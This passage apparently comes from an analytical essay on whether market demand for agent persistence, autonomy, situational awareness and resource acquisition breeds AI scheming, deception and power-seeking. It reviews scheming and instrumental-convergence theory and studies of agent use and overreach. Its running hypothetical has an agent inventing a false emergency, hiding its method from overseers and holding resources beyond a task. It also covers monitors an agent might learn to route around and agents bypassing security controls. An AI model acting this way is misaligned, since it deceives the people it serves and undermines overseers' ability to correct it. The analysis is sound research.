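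Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their optimism by accepting that competition can make products less safe. Companies in the American garment, meatpacking, steamboat and mining industries raced to the bottom on safety because they could pass the costs to others and customers could not easily judge how safe a product was. Regulation ended those races by making companies bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Even researchers still disagree about which effects recommendation algorithms cause, and competition pushed companies towards more aggressive recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

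An agent that crashes a company's database is more like the car, while one that misleads a supplier on its customer's behalf is more like the recommendation algorithm. The customer benefits, the supplier may never find out, and nothing unusual may appear in the log. Liability rules could make the customer or the developer pay for such harm, but only if someone discovers it. Companies will be tempted to have another AI system do the checking because it costs little. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence when the two systems have the same blind spots. A checker built on the same model as the flood agent might well miss the omission when the summary mentions only "a second supplier".

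## What strategic deception and power-seeking require

Even if buyers' choices spread the four capabilities, an AI system may need something more to deceive people strategically or seek power. The most detailed account of what it would need is Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, which uses "scheming" narrowly to mean behaving well in training in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* examines three prerequisites: situational awareness, a goal that reaches beyond the training episode, and a decision to earn reward as part of a plan to gain power.

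### Two kinds of awareness

Scheming requires situational awareness, meaning that the model understands that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and roughly how the world works. Carlsmith expects capable models to learn the general part of this knowledge, such as how developers train language models, from their training text.

He is less sure about self-locating knowledge, such as which company is training a given model. A model that outputs "I am GPT-4" may understand the statement or may have memorised it. But he thinks many useful products need this knowledge. A robot butler has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, know the time to schedule appointments, and know its own abilities to judge which tasks to accept. An assistant that answers email and books meetings needs much the same knowledge. Coding is a possible exception, since a system might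 write good programs while knowing little about its own situation. In the flood case, a system might not need such knowledge to write the simulation, but it does need it to buy the machines.

A schemer may not need much self-locating knowledge. Carlsmith points out that a model could decide that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will serve its goals best by performing well in training now. Withholding the developer's name or the details of the reward would therefore not reliably prevent scheming.

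Strategic awareness, the term from his earlier report, concerns power rather than training, so an agent could have it without knowing how developers trained it. A model might also recognise that it is in training and know which answers score well, but have no plans that power could help or hinder. Power-seeking requires strategic awareness, and scheming requires knowledge of training as well, because a schemer expects its good behaviour in training to bring it power later. The flood task rewards strategic awareness directly, but an agent would learn about training only as part of a broad education.

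### Goals that outlast the episode

An episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is the period over which training actively pushes a model to get good results. If training scores the flood agent only on whether the simulation is ready on Monday, the episode ends on Monday. An agent that cares only about that result has no reason to care what happens on Tuesday, but a schemer does, because it behaves well now to gain power later.

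*Scheming AIs* describes two ways training might produce such a goal. It might by chance produce a long-range goal that goes with good performance, and that goal might later give the model a reason to feign cooperation. Or, once a model understands its training, giving it a long-range goal might be the easiest way to raise its score. A weakness of the second explanation is that training changes a model in small steps, and each step towards scheming would have to improve the score by itself. Training also works against long-range goals until the model understands its situation, because the model loses reward whenever it sacrifices present results for later ones.

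Customer demand could affect this prerequisite. Carlsmith thinks long-range goals are more likely in models that developers deliberately train to work over long periods, and he expects developers to have incentives to train them this way. One of his examples is an agent told to make a lot of money for a company over the next year. Training on such tasks might produce a goal that lasts beyond the year, because a desire for profit has no natural end date.

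### Earning reward in order to gain power

The remaining prerequisite is the strategic belief that earning reward now will bring more power later, either to the model itself or to other AIs. In the usual account, the model behaves well so that training won't change its goals, then acts on those goals when it gets the chance.

This plan might not work. Training could keep changing the model's goals while it plays along, especially if those goals are hard to separate from its skills and habits. Even if its goals survive, the model might never gain enough power to justify the wait. Scheming also takes effort, since the model has to keep checking whether it is time to defect. Developers can make this harder by putting the model under time pressure, or by making real chances to escape hard to distinguish from traps. Carlsmith also considers versions in which AIs with different goals cooperate,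 or in which AIs happen to have similar goals, but he finds some of these more speculative.

In 2023, Joe Carlsmith put the chance that a model would be a schemer at about 25 per cent if it were goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than humans, and trained by ordinary methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. These conditions already include most of what customers want from an agent. His figure is a rough personal estimate, but it implies that a model with all those abilities would probably not be a schemer.

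### Deception without a hidden goal

Most lies require less than that. As Carlsmith notes, a model that wants only to score well in the current episode can pretend to share its developers' aims. In the flood case, the agent could invent the emergency without caring what happens after Monday.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, gives a broader account, in which deception arises from an incentive, a capability and a trigger. Incentives come from training, for example when a flawed score rewards a misleading answer. The capability consists of perceiving the world and oneself, planning strategically, and carrying out the plan. Triggers include gaps in supervision, unfamiliar conditions and pressure from the environment. The flood case can include all three factors. A check that counts only running machines creates the incentive during training, and the absent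 engineer and approaching deadline provide a trigger. If the agent understands what the provider wants to hear, it can plan and carry out the deception.

According to the survey's summary, systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. But if an agent with a strong aversion to lying stays honest under pressure, one can always say that its incentive was insufficient, so the claim gives little idea of how often any particular agent will lie. It does show where to look for a motive, which need not be one of the agent's own goals.

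### Instrumental convergence

The main theory of why AI systems might seek power is instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed from 2012. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Certain means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's list is self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.
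2. Intelligent agents tend to pursue means that raise their chance of success.
3. Therefore many intelligent agents will probably pursue these means, even if their final goals have little in common.

Bostrom adds the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If that is right, nobody can infer from an AI's intelligence that it will want to leave people in control. *Instrumental Convergence*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would want to survive and to stop people from building rivals, whatever else it wanted. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite instrumental convergence as one reason to doubt that alignment will keep humanity safe.

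The second premise is the weak point because it leaves out costs. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If Sia stopped to hoard resources or improve her own mind, the milk would arrive later. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument first needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

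Agents can also have several goals at once. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) says that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful to agents, that they will pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An argument about commercial agents doesn't depend on the last claim, because an agent can do harm, for example by emptying a provider's emergency reserve, without coming close to controlling humanity.

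### What Turner and colleagues proved

Several researchers have tried to put the theory on a mathematical footing. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known results in 2021. As Thorstad presents their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

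Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which is excluded because power concerns the future. γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is an average over possible reward functions. A state has a lot of power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

Suppose an agent can either switch off for good or enter a room with two places, A and B, and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to these three outcomes. Switching off has the highest reward in two of them, and A or B does in the other four. If the agent cares mainly about the long run, entering the room is therefore best in two thirds of the cases. With n places in the room, the share is n/(n + 1), or about 91 per cent for ten places.

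Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the paths open to an agent after action A include a relabelled copy of the paths open after action B, then A is the better action under at least as many arrangements of rewards as B is. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most arrangements favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues then conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

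### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what people infer from it. Avoiding shutdown is different from taking power from people, and the step from one to the other is only a conjecture. The theorems are also compatible with an agent that shuts itself down because it regards shutdown as best.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems count possible rewards, while developers choose particular ones. For example, a person who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. If the values of these actions were shuffled, helping her would usually not be the best choice, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to attack her. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later suggested that most settings of an AI's reward would, at scale, train systems that seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved, and that they need a separate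 argument that good rewards are hard to choose.

In one objection, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but never leave. In the small example above, suppose that switching off leads to ten such places instead of one. The highest reward is then in the room in only one arrangement out of six, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose Dreamland. A defender of the theorems might answer that a sophisticated agent would recognize that all these places are much alike, but then counting states is also a poor guide to whether agents avoid shutdown. The defender might instead accept that agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy remedy.

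Developers who train for commercial success do not pick rewards at random, so the objection about chosen rewards matters more in a market. Their rewards may still favour staying switched on. If an ordinary task reward gives a score only for finished work, an agent shut down halfway through loses the whole score. This argument is more direct than the theorems because it doesn't require counting reward functions. But it supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw from them, since such a reward gives the agent no reason to resist shutdown once the work is done.

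### Gallow's case for divergence

Gallow grants his opponents that Sia chooses rationally and that her desires are drawn at random from all the desires she could have. He represents these desires as a function that gives each possible world a number, with no world more likely than another to please her. He then asks what she would choose.

In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to choose either one, whatever the acts are. In other decisions, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, provided her desires follow a normal distribution. She also tends to keep her present desires in many decisions, and to prefer acts that allow more choices later. For example, suppose five prizes appear, one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. Each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so she takes the first one only a fifth of the time.

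Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. Having more choices can even conflict with survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette that leads to another choice if she survives. If her desires are drawn at random, she may well prefer to play, because the roulette branch contains more things she might want. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

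The tendency to keep one's goals matters a lot in practice, because customers and developers often change an agent's instructions. It is also the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's analysis supports most. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that rationality does not require even this, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. The argument only concerns what rationality requires, and training might still make an AI keep its goals.

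### Tarsney's reply

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers both critics with a more general definition of power. He treats an agent's position as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. One position gives more power than another if its set contains all of the other's lotteries and at least one more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position, but not certain to. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1 and will accept some risk to reach it.

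Survival fits this definition if a surviving agent can do nothing, because it can then bring about whatever would have happened if it had been destroyed, and it has other options as well. But this assumes that the agent sees no difference between doing nothing and no longer existing. Gallow's model lets agents care about how a result comes about, and much of the disagreement comes from this difference. An agent scored in training only on the number of running machines is closer to Tarsney's model, since an honest request and a false emergency lead to the same outcome. If training also scores the method, the agent has reason to distinguish them.

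Tarsney also proves a limit of his own approach. Suppose there are three outcomes. In position X, an agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. In position Y, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and get each of the others with probability 1/5. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 has an expected value of 1 in X and 4/5 in Y. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 has an expected value of 1/2 in X and 3/5 in Y. Without knowing something about agents' goals, nobody can say which position they are more likely to choose.

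He concludes that convergence is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It is much less predictive in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent might want. Today's commercial agents are in the second situation. The flood agent faces quotas, bills and other people's passwords, and we can't tell from theory alone how it will weigh them.

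### From long tasks to lasting goals

All these arguments start from an agent that already has a goal. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that an AI that succeeds at long tasks will also have goals. In his purely behavioural sense, an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

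Long tasks in the real world bring repeated surprises. A system that strayed from its target after each one would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to it. Soares considers this almost a tautology. Some early evidence also suggests that simple abilities underlie success on longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable autonomous work. In its preliminary results, a simple test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with performance on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. That result concerns ability and is not evidence about whether an agent's goal lasts.

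Soares adds that an AI may not learn to want what its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to want good meals, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control. Likewise, he expects an AI to pursue a mix of things that correlated with success in training, and to be very good at getting around obstacles, including people who try to shut it down.

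The opposing view is that an agent can pursue an assigned goal and then stop. Long tasks plainly require an agent to return to its target after a quota error, but keeping the target after the engineer withdraws it is a different kind of stability. If the engineer assigns a different job and the agent works on it just as persistently, the agent has kept its skill without keeping its original goal. A stop order doesn't have to be an obstacle either. If the task is to secure machines until the engineer says otherwise, obeying the order is part of the task.

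Soares's comparison with evolution still gives a reason to doubt that the written task describes what the agent is really pursuing. An agent might follow each new instruction only because doing so has usually served something else it learned to want. But whether this happens depends on how training shapes goals, and it does not follow from the fact that long tasks require persistence. Under the behavioural definition, an agent that completes long tasks almost certainly "wants" something, but the definition leaves open whether anyone can redirect what it wants.

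A later review, posted beneath *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, describes three ways to avoid the danger even if Soares is right about that correlation. An AI could also want to act with integrity, and that could outweigh its other aim when the two conflict. Developers might build the AI's drive so that it does not extend to turning against people in new situations. Or people could decline to build such systems and keep a human in the loop. Buyers have a direct reason to resist the third option, since waiting for a person is slow, but less reason to resist the first two, provided the agent still finishes its work.

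### What the capabilities leave out

The table sets each capability beside the part it plays in these theories.

| Capability | What the customer gets | Role in the theories | Necessary for the harm? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Work that suits the user, the date and the agent's own limits | Lets a model work out what training rewards and when nobody is checking | Scheming: yes, though a rough idea of training may be enough. Other deception: only a grasp of what someone else believes | A reason to mislead and, for scheming, a goal beyond the episode |
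| Persistence | Finished jobs despite errors and refusals | Keeps the agent returning to its target, which is "wanting" in Soares's sense | Deception: no, since one lie at the first attempt is enough. Power-seeking: mainly when people resist | A tendency to treat limits and stop orders as obstacles |
| Resource acquisition | The machines, money and access a job needs | Serves many different goals, according to instrumental convergence | Deception: no. Power-seeking: some way to gain or keep power, which could be resisting correction | A reason to take more than the job needs, or to keep it afterwards |
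| Autonomous goal pursuit | Work over nights and weekends without approvals | Connects a lie or an extra resource to a later result | Planning: yes. Long periods without supervision: no | A goal that conflicts with what people want, or indifference to how it reaches an assigned one |

Hardly any customer would knowingly pay for an agent with a goal of its own or a motive to hide it. For scheming, this weakens the charge against the market considerably. Let A be situational awareness, G a goal beyond the episode and M the decision to earn reward in order to gain power. Then

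P(scheming) = P(A) × P(G | A) × P(M | A and G).

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all models have the awareness, 4 per cent of those also have such a long-range goal, and half of the models with both decide to scheme. Then 1 per cent of all models scheme. If demand gives every model the awareness and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 2 per cent. If training for year-long tasks also raises the share with long-range goals from 4 to 20 per cent, the rate rises to 10 per cent. Demand for very long tasks could therefore matter more than demand for awareness. Carlsmith's argument gives a reason to suspect that training for such tasks makes long-range goals more common, but it includes no measurement of the effect.

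The missing items are much less reassuring about deception on the customer's behalf. The agent that invents an emergency has no goal except the one the engineer gave it. It has a motive to hide its method whenever an honest account would lead someone to stop it. The engineer unintentionally creates this motive by setting a firm deadline where quotas apply. The agent then lacks only a willingness to lie, which training can strengthen or weaken.

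Power-seeking lies between these cases. An agent with no goal of its own can reserve too many machines to finish a single job. To hold on to power for long, though, it needs a reason that outlasts the job. A simulation due on Monday gives it almost no reason to keep administrator rights on Tuesday, but a standing instruction to keep all the firm's simulations running does give it a reason. The customer who writes that instruction has given the agent a lasting goal, but not permission to protect that goal from the firm's own administrators.

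## What usage records, product documents and surveys show about demand

The best evidence that customers value a capability is that they chose it when they could easily have declined it. Advertisements and user guides are weaker evidence because they show only what sellers think customers want, though sellers lose money if they guess wrong. A feature's existence is even weaker evidence, since hardly anyone may use it. By this standard, the evidence of demand is strong for autonomy (at least in software work), moderate for persistence, and thin for situational awareness and resource acquisition.

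### Autonomy

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives detailed figures on how much autonomy people allow agents. It draws on use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and on a sample of about a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

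At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. That these users chose to switch the prompts off is good evidence that they preferred to work without them.

The figures are weaker evidence that experience changes people's minds. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted agents to have more autonomy from the start, and people who disliked working this way may have left early.

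Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Many of the customers who had given up approvals therefore still controlled the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

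The longest turns grew from late September 2025 to early January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. But the median stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled in a month and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

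The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so better models are unlikely to explain all of the increase. Anthropic concludes that people allow models less autonomy than the models could handle. For comparison, the research group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with about a 50% success rate. METR's figure measures how long a person would need, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran. If Anthropic is right, customers in early 2026 already had more autonomy available than they chose to use, so they were not waiting for more autonomous models.

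Among agents that customers built, people were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. About 80 per cent of all calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true level is probably lower. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before using it. A law firm or a hospital might be slower to stop requiring human approval.

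### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. They left Claude about 80 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about five actions for each message from a novice and about twelve for each message from an expert.

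In the flood case, the engineer likewise sets the deadline and the budget and leaves the agent to decide the rest, including which provider to ask, what to tell it, and whether to obey a quota or try to get around it. Customers therefore most readily hand over the decisions in which an agent can overreach.

By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39 per cent of its proposed plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. Users seem to read plans with some care and to regard individual permission requests mostly as a delay.

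Anthropic responded with "auto mode", in which a separate automatic check reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that customers cannot start a large task and walk away if they must constantly approve actions. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. Auto mode may not have caused this increase, because the busiest engineers may also be the first to adopt it.

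On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Users who ran Claude Code without approvals before then had chosen to do so, but many have since kept the default. High use of auto mode after that date is therefore much weaker evidence of demand than the earlier figures.

### Persistence

Most of the evidence of demand for persistence comes from instructions that developers write for their customers. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) advised anyone building an agent to include three reminders in the system prompt. The first was to "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". The others were to use tools instead of guessing and to plan before each action.

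OpenAI reported that the three reminders together raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of real software faults, by close to 20 per cent. It gave no individual figure for the instruction to keep going, although people sometimes attribute the whole gain to persistence. In a separate comparison, asking for explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4 per cent. The test counts only solved problems, so an agent loses nothing by persisting when it should have stopped. The gain shows why a developer would want persistence, but not whether customers would like its other effects.

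OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* contains nearly the same wording for customers who want more "eagerness" and fewer clarifying questions. It also explains how to make the model search less before it acts, so OpenAI evidently expected some customers to want more eagerness and others to want less.

The advice for the next generation of models shows that developers do not always train for more persistence. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, so it can stop when a user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. OpenAI suggests instructions to correct this, including one that tells the model not to introduce warnings or approval steps "due to hypothetical risk". Evidently OpenAI expected some customers to find the questions a nuisance.

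OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* still suggests telling the model to persist until the task is done, but it adds limits that the basic 2025 reminder lacked. The model should also be told to make sure it has authorisation, state its assumptions, and stop before irreversible or destructive actions. OpenAI may have added these limits because customers complained about agents that went too far, or because newer models can follow more detailed instructions. Tests of finished agents would be needed to show whether the wording also affects how often they deceive people.

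Companies advertise persistence when they launch AI models. When Amazon began offering Claude Fable 5 to its cloud customers, it said the model could work for days at a time. Anthropic said the same model stays focused across millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At least some customers use agents this way. Nuro, which Anthropic names as a user of auto mode, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished code in the morning.

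All this is moderate evidence of demand. Two companies that compete for the same customers have promoted their models' persistence for several generations, which they would be unlikely to do if buyers were indifferent. But there is no record of customers paying more for an agent, or switching to it, because it was more persistent than an otherwise similar one.

### Situational awareness

A few products give a model information about its own circumstances. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that lets a customer set a token budget for a job and shows Claude a running countdown. If the budget is 100,000 tokens and Claude uses 5,000 to think and request a file, it sees that about 95,000 remain and can decide whether it has enough left for another search or should start its summary. The feature is in beta and off by default, and the budget is advisory.

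The history of a related feature makes it hard to argue that demand is growing. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are the only Claude models that automatically receive updates on how much room remains in their context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. If customers had clearly valued these updates, Anthropic would have had a reason to keep them in newer models. But it now offers task budgets and automatic summaries of long conversations, which may serve the same purpose.

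A developer known as hesreallyhim offers *context-awareness*, an add-on that tells Claude Code how full its context window is, how fast it is filling up, and roughly how many more tool calls will fit. The developer complains that Claude Code shows the first of these figures to the user but not to the model. This is one anecdote, so it doesn't show how many customers share the complaint.

Sellers mainly present this kind of awareness as a way to help agents persist. In its advice for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic noted that a model might stop work too early as it neared the limit of its context window. It suggested telling the model that the system would summarise the conversation automatically, so it did not need to stop, and that it should be "as persistent and autonomous as possible". A customer who wants long jobs finished may therefore get a more aware agent without asking for one.

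A model can't tell from any of these features whether it is in training or whether its task is a test. Knowing how many tokens remain is situational awareness, but it is of little use to a schemer. Auto mode can give Claude knowledge that is somewhat more relevant to overreach. When the automatic check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route, so during a session it can learn which actions the check blocks. Customers use auto mode to avoid interruptions, and there is no evidence in Anthropic's account that they want an agent that knows what its overseers will block.

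### Resource acquisition

Sub-agents are the clearest example of a product that lets agents obtain resources. A sub-agent is another copy of a model that an agent starts to divide up its work, and the customer pays for the extra computing power. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 promotes teams of agents as a feature and quotes a satisfied customer who runs them on research problems. OpenAI later warned that GPT-6 Astra might start fewer sub-agents than a customer wanted, and suggested instructing it to delegate whenever that would save time or improve quality. This suggests that some customers want agents to use more computing power when the customer has switched the feature on.

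Anthropic classified half a million completed Claude Code turns and found that in 12 per cent of the cases where Claude stopped of its own accord, it was asking for missing passwords, keys or permissions. Ordinary jobs evidently require resources that the agent lacks. But this sample includes only cases in which the agent stopped, so it cannot show how often an agent found a key itself and carried on.

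Anthropic also advertises limits on this capability. In one of its examples of auto mode, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the automatic check blocked it. By presenting this as a reason to use the product, Anthropic assumes that customers want an agent to obtain only the access a job needs.

There is less evidence about agents that spend money. Anthropic's study found a group of agents making cryptocurrency trades for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, but the company could not tell whether the trades were real. Finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few per cent of tool calls. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) analyses a market in which agents search, negotiate and pay on people's behalf. It gives economic reasons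 why people might want such agents but does not measure how many do.

### Complaints from users

Users' complaints show which faults they notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. They read a small set of posts to define types of failure, then had a language model search the rest. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Two researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 95 per cent of the model's labels were right, but that it had missed roughly a third of the failures.

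The table sorts some of these counts by the capability they concern. Mittal and colleagues use a different grouping, with 23 categories in all.

| | Complaints about too much | Complaints about too little |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acted outside the task: 498. Took a consequential step without asking: 276 | Asked when it should have gone ahead: 81 |
| Persistence | Kept running without making progress: 1,017 | Stopped before the task was finished: 301 |
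| Resources | Used far more than the task justified: 603. Started unnecessary sub-agents or gave them too much access: 42 | No category |
| Situational awareness | No category | Misstated which tools it had: 204. Misstated the state of its files or surroundings: 213 |

On autonomy, complaints about agents going too far outnumber complaints about agents asking too often by 774 to 81, or almost ten to one. These counts don't reliably measure how often each problem occurs, because people are usually more likely to post about an agent deleting a folder than about having to click "yes" once too often. If they are ten times as likely to post about overreach as about needless questions, the two problems are about equally common.

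Mittal and colleagues checked the Reddit counts by surveying 73 frequent users of agents. Each read short descriptions of five types of failure and said whether they had experienced them. The share of users who had experienced a type of failure was practically uncorrelated with how often it appeared on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). The Reddit counts are therefore evidence of what kinds of failure occur, but not of how often they occur.

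In the same survey, participants rated the seriousness of each failure on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated needless questions at 1.9, stopping too early at 2.4, and bypassing a security control at 4.2. They also said they would be unlikely to delegate to an agent again after it bypassed a security control. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 1.9 and 4.2 is large. In the terms of the earlier sales model, buyers attach a penalty to overreach. The ratings cannot show whether that penalty is large enough to make overreach decline, because nobody asked participants how much finished work they would give up to avoid overreach.

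The complaints about persistence should be read with similar caution. A looping agent uses up time and money, but customers don't pay for that kind of persistence. Mittal and colleagues also left out posts in which an agent could not do the task, and some of those users might have wanted it to try harder. The complaints about misstated tools do add a little to the thin evidence on situational awareness. One user's agent insisted that it could not send email although it was connected to the user's account. Users want an agent to be right about what it can do, but they rated this failure the least serious, at 1.8.

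### Preferences in a survey and an experiment

In 2025, researchers at Stanford University asked American workers which of their own tasks they would like AI agents to take over. According to *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), workers were positive about automation for 46.1 per cent of tasks, even after considering job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. They mainly wanted to hand over repetitive, low-value tasks. Workers can welcome help with a task and still want a large part in it, and the survey also introduced a five-level "Human Agency Scale" to measure how much a person needs to be involved for a task to go well.

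For more than half of the tasks in the survey, workers did not actively want automation. The survey covered occupations across the economy, while Claude Code users have already decided to use an agent, mostly for software, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Claude Code figures. Employers also buy much of the software that workers use, and they may want to automate tasks that employees would prefer to keep.

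An experiment from August 2026 more directly compares what people say with what they do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited people who did not work in the software industry and analysed results from 113 of them. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were part of the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

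Yan divided the participants into three groups. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and referred the others to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

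People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about spending money, which is a strong stated preference for control. But when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach it put to them. In this group, 60 per cent of the overreach went ahead, compared with about 40 per cent among people who had decided on every action and 46 per cent among those who had the model's help. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules.

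The spending decisions show the same pattern. Of the 31 people whose rule was that the assistant must ask before spending money, 19 then approved the lounge pass, which nobody had told it to buy. The exercise took about 11 minutes and involved no real money, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own money. Yan also added some participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment, and the difference between that group and the one with the model's help was not statistically reliable. Still, participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

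### Why answers and choices differ

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people express in words, from revealed preferences, which they show by their choices. At face value, Yan's participants said they wanted to be asked, then revealed that they did not much mind the lounge pass. Such a gap can arise for several reasons even when everyone is sincere.

People tend to be more cautious about a general question, such as whether an assistant should spend their money without asking, than about a particular case, such as buying a cheap lounge pass on a tiring day of travel. Requiring the assistant to ask also takes little effort when a person writes the rule, but each later request takes time and attention.

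People soon stop checking permission requests carefully. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers knew they weren't working on real projects, which may have made them careless. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant approvals do not make people safer but pointed out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

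An approval is therefore poor evidence that the user wanted the action. The 97 per cent approval rate in real use probably reflects a mix of routine requests, trust in the agent and clicking without reading.

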